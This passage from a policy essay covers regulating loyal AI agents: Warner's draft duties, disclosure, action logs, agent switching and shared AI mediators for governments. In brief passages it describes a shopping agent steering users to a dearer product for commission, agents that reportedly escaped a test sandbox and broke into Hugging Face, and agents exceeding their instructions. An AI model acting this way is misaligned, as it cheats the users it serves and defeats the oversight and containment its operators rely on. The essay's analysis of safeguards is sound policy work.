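**Loyalty.** Kolt explains that a human agent's duty of loyalty forbids the agent to profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or use her confidential information for somebody else. Warner's draft gives AI agents similar duties, which users can't sign away. A shopping agent that ignored a €90 pair of shoes to earn a commission on the same pair at €115 would break those duties.

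In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose placing the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no money to pay damages. They would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. New law seems necessary because AI providers generally don't accept such duties in their consumer contracts (Greenwood, 2026, *Loyal Agent Evals*).

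Private lawsuits probably wouldn't be enough, because a shopper is unlikely to notice that she overpaid by €25, or to sue if she did. A regulator could act for everybody affected. Warner's draft would also have the FTC treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so steering a million people could be very expensive.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects these duties to strain companies that rely on targeted advertising and to push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. Users might then have to pay for assistants that are now free, though they could save money on what the assistants buy.

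It may be hard to decide who has been disloyal. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, developers, toolmakers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, so no single party is responsible for its loyalty. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that an honest mistake about what a shopper wants could look just like self-preferencing. Testing an agent many times would help tell the two apart, because honest mistakes shouldn't consistently favour its owner's products.

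A neutral mediator can't put both the baker's interests and the miller's first, so a duty of impartiality would suit it better. That duty could require the mediator's owner to avoid any financial interest in the outcome and to give both sides the same chance to be heard.

**Disclosure.** A rule could require an assistant's owner to tell users when a shop has paid for a recommendation. This would be cheap, and Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC's existing guidelines on endorsements should already apply in theory. They don't think disclosure would be enough, because users need time and skill to judge it, and an alternative to switch to if they dislike what they learn. A shopper who knows about a commission also still doesn't know which products the assistant left out.

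Rules could also require companies to disclose when an AI system is making the decisions. This would mainly help the other side decide how much to trust a message or whether to ask to deal with a person. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists disclosure among guiding principles for automated decisions, alongside traceability and a ban on discriminating against automated decision-making. The ban matters because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can refuse to serve it, as Amazon did with Muse.

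**Logs.** Under Warner's draft, an agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to its user on request. Goodman points out that reliable records of why an agent did something aren't available yet. A list of its actions would still be useful, because it could show that the agent opened the €90 shop's page and then bought from the €115 shop, a choice its provider would need to explain.

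A full negotiation log also contains both sides' private limits, so whoever keeps it can observe them. The mediator could encrypt the log and publish only its hash, which would reveal any later changes. An auditor could decrypt the log if somebody complained. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* suggests independent audits and simulations, which could test an agent without anyone reading real customers' negotiations.

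**Choosing and switching.** Goodman compares the right to choose and switch agents to a 1968 American ruling that telephone monopolies had to let customers attach other companies' devices. Warner's draft would require platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users to let a user's chosen agent do what the user can do. A platform could set security standards and charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to its costs and risks. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to explain why and allow time for a fix, provisionally 14 days. The agent's provider could then appeal to the FTC.

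This would probably have forced Amazon to give Muse access. The draft's definition of a platform also includes AI services, so it would almost certainly cover ChatGPT. A new assistant might then be able to retrieve a user's ChatGPT history with her permission, and OpenAI would find it harder to block the transfer.

A University of Reading (2023) seminar paper suggests that EU consumer law should give consumers a right to use digital assistants and forbid traders from designing websites that block these assistants. The European Law Institute's non-binding *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, completed in 2025, would also make the suppliers of assistants liable to third parties in some cases.

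The main risk of opening platforms to more agents is that some will be dangerous. On the day Warner introduced his bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill lets platforms require security measures but doesn't settle who pays when a properly identified agent exceeds its instructions.

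Registration would help the FTC remove dangerous agents, but it would also give the government the power to exclude agents. Goodman warns that the FTC has become less independent since 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire its commissioners. A president who disliked an AI company could push the FTC to remove that company's agents from the register. Clear grounds for removal and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger.

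### Could governments share a mediator?

A mediator for rival governments would need most of these protections, along with a host that neither side could pressure. The location of every copy of the data would matter more than the mediator's official home, even if the host were a United Nations body or a neutral country such as Switzerland. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which allowed the US Treasury to obtain them. A computer that the delegations used in the same room and wiped after the talks would be safer than a distant data centre.

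Training a new model together would be expensive, and the governments would have to agree on what to teach it. They could instead start with an open-weight model that both could download and test, though an American or Chinese company would probably have made it. They could also use one model from each side and consider only the proposals that both models rated as fair. This would reduce the danger from bias in either model, but would also rule out some good deals.

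Each government could help audit the mediator by submitting secret test cases. In one test, an auditor would swap the names of the upstream and downstream countries and change nothing else. If the proposed division of the water changed, the model would be favouring a country rather than responding to its circumstances. An independent body could keep the sealed logs, but governments would probably insist that its staff open them only with both sides' consent.

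Powerful states might refuse even a well-designed mediator. As in the river game, a government with a much better negotiating system has less reason to share a mediator. It would also have to reveal its real limits to the mediator, and a leak could weaken its position for years. Great powers have often resisted outside judgment. The United States withdrew from the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea.

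Agreeing to mediation commits a state to less than agreeing to a court's judgment, because either side can reject the mediator's proposals. But a government could look unreasonable if it publicly rejected a proposal that most other countries considered fair, so a powerful state might prefer not to receive one. It would be more likely to take part if rejected proposals stayed secret.

Smaller states have more to gain from mediators that no party controls, since they can't easily build systems to match those of a powerful neighbour. They could start with talks over fishing quotas or river flows, where much of the data is already public and mistakes can usually be corrected. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

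Powerful states may be more interested in an AI system that checks whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Forethought describes an AI auditor that would examine one party's confidential records, answer questions agreed in advance and then delete the data. The United States and China might use one to check whether officers spend more than a few seconds reviewing an AI system's recommendation before they approve an attack. Forethought considers this harder than most of its other ideas, because the auditor would have to be extremely reliable. It would also need to detect fake records, since either government could prepare convincing ones.
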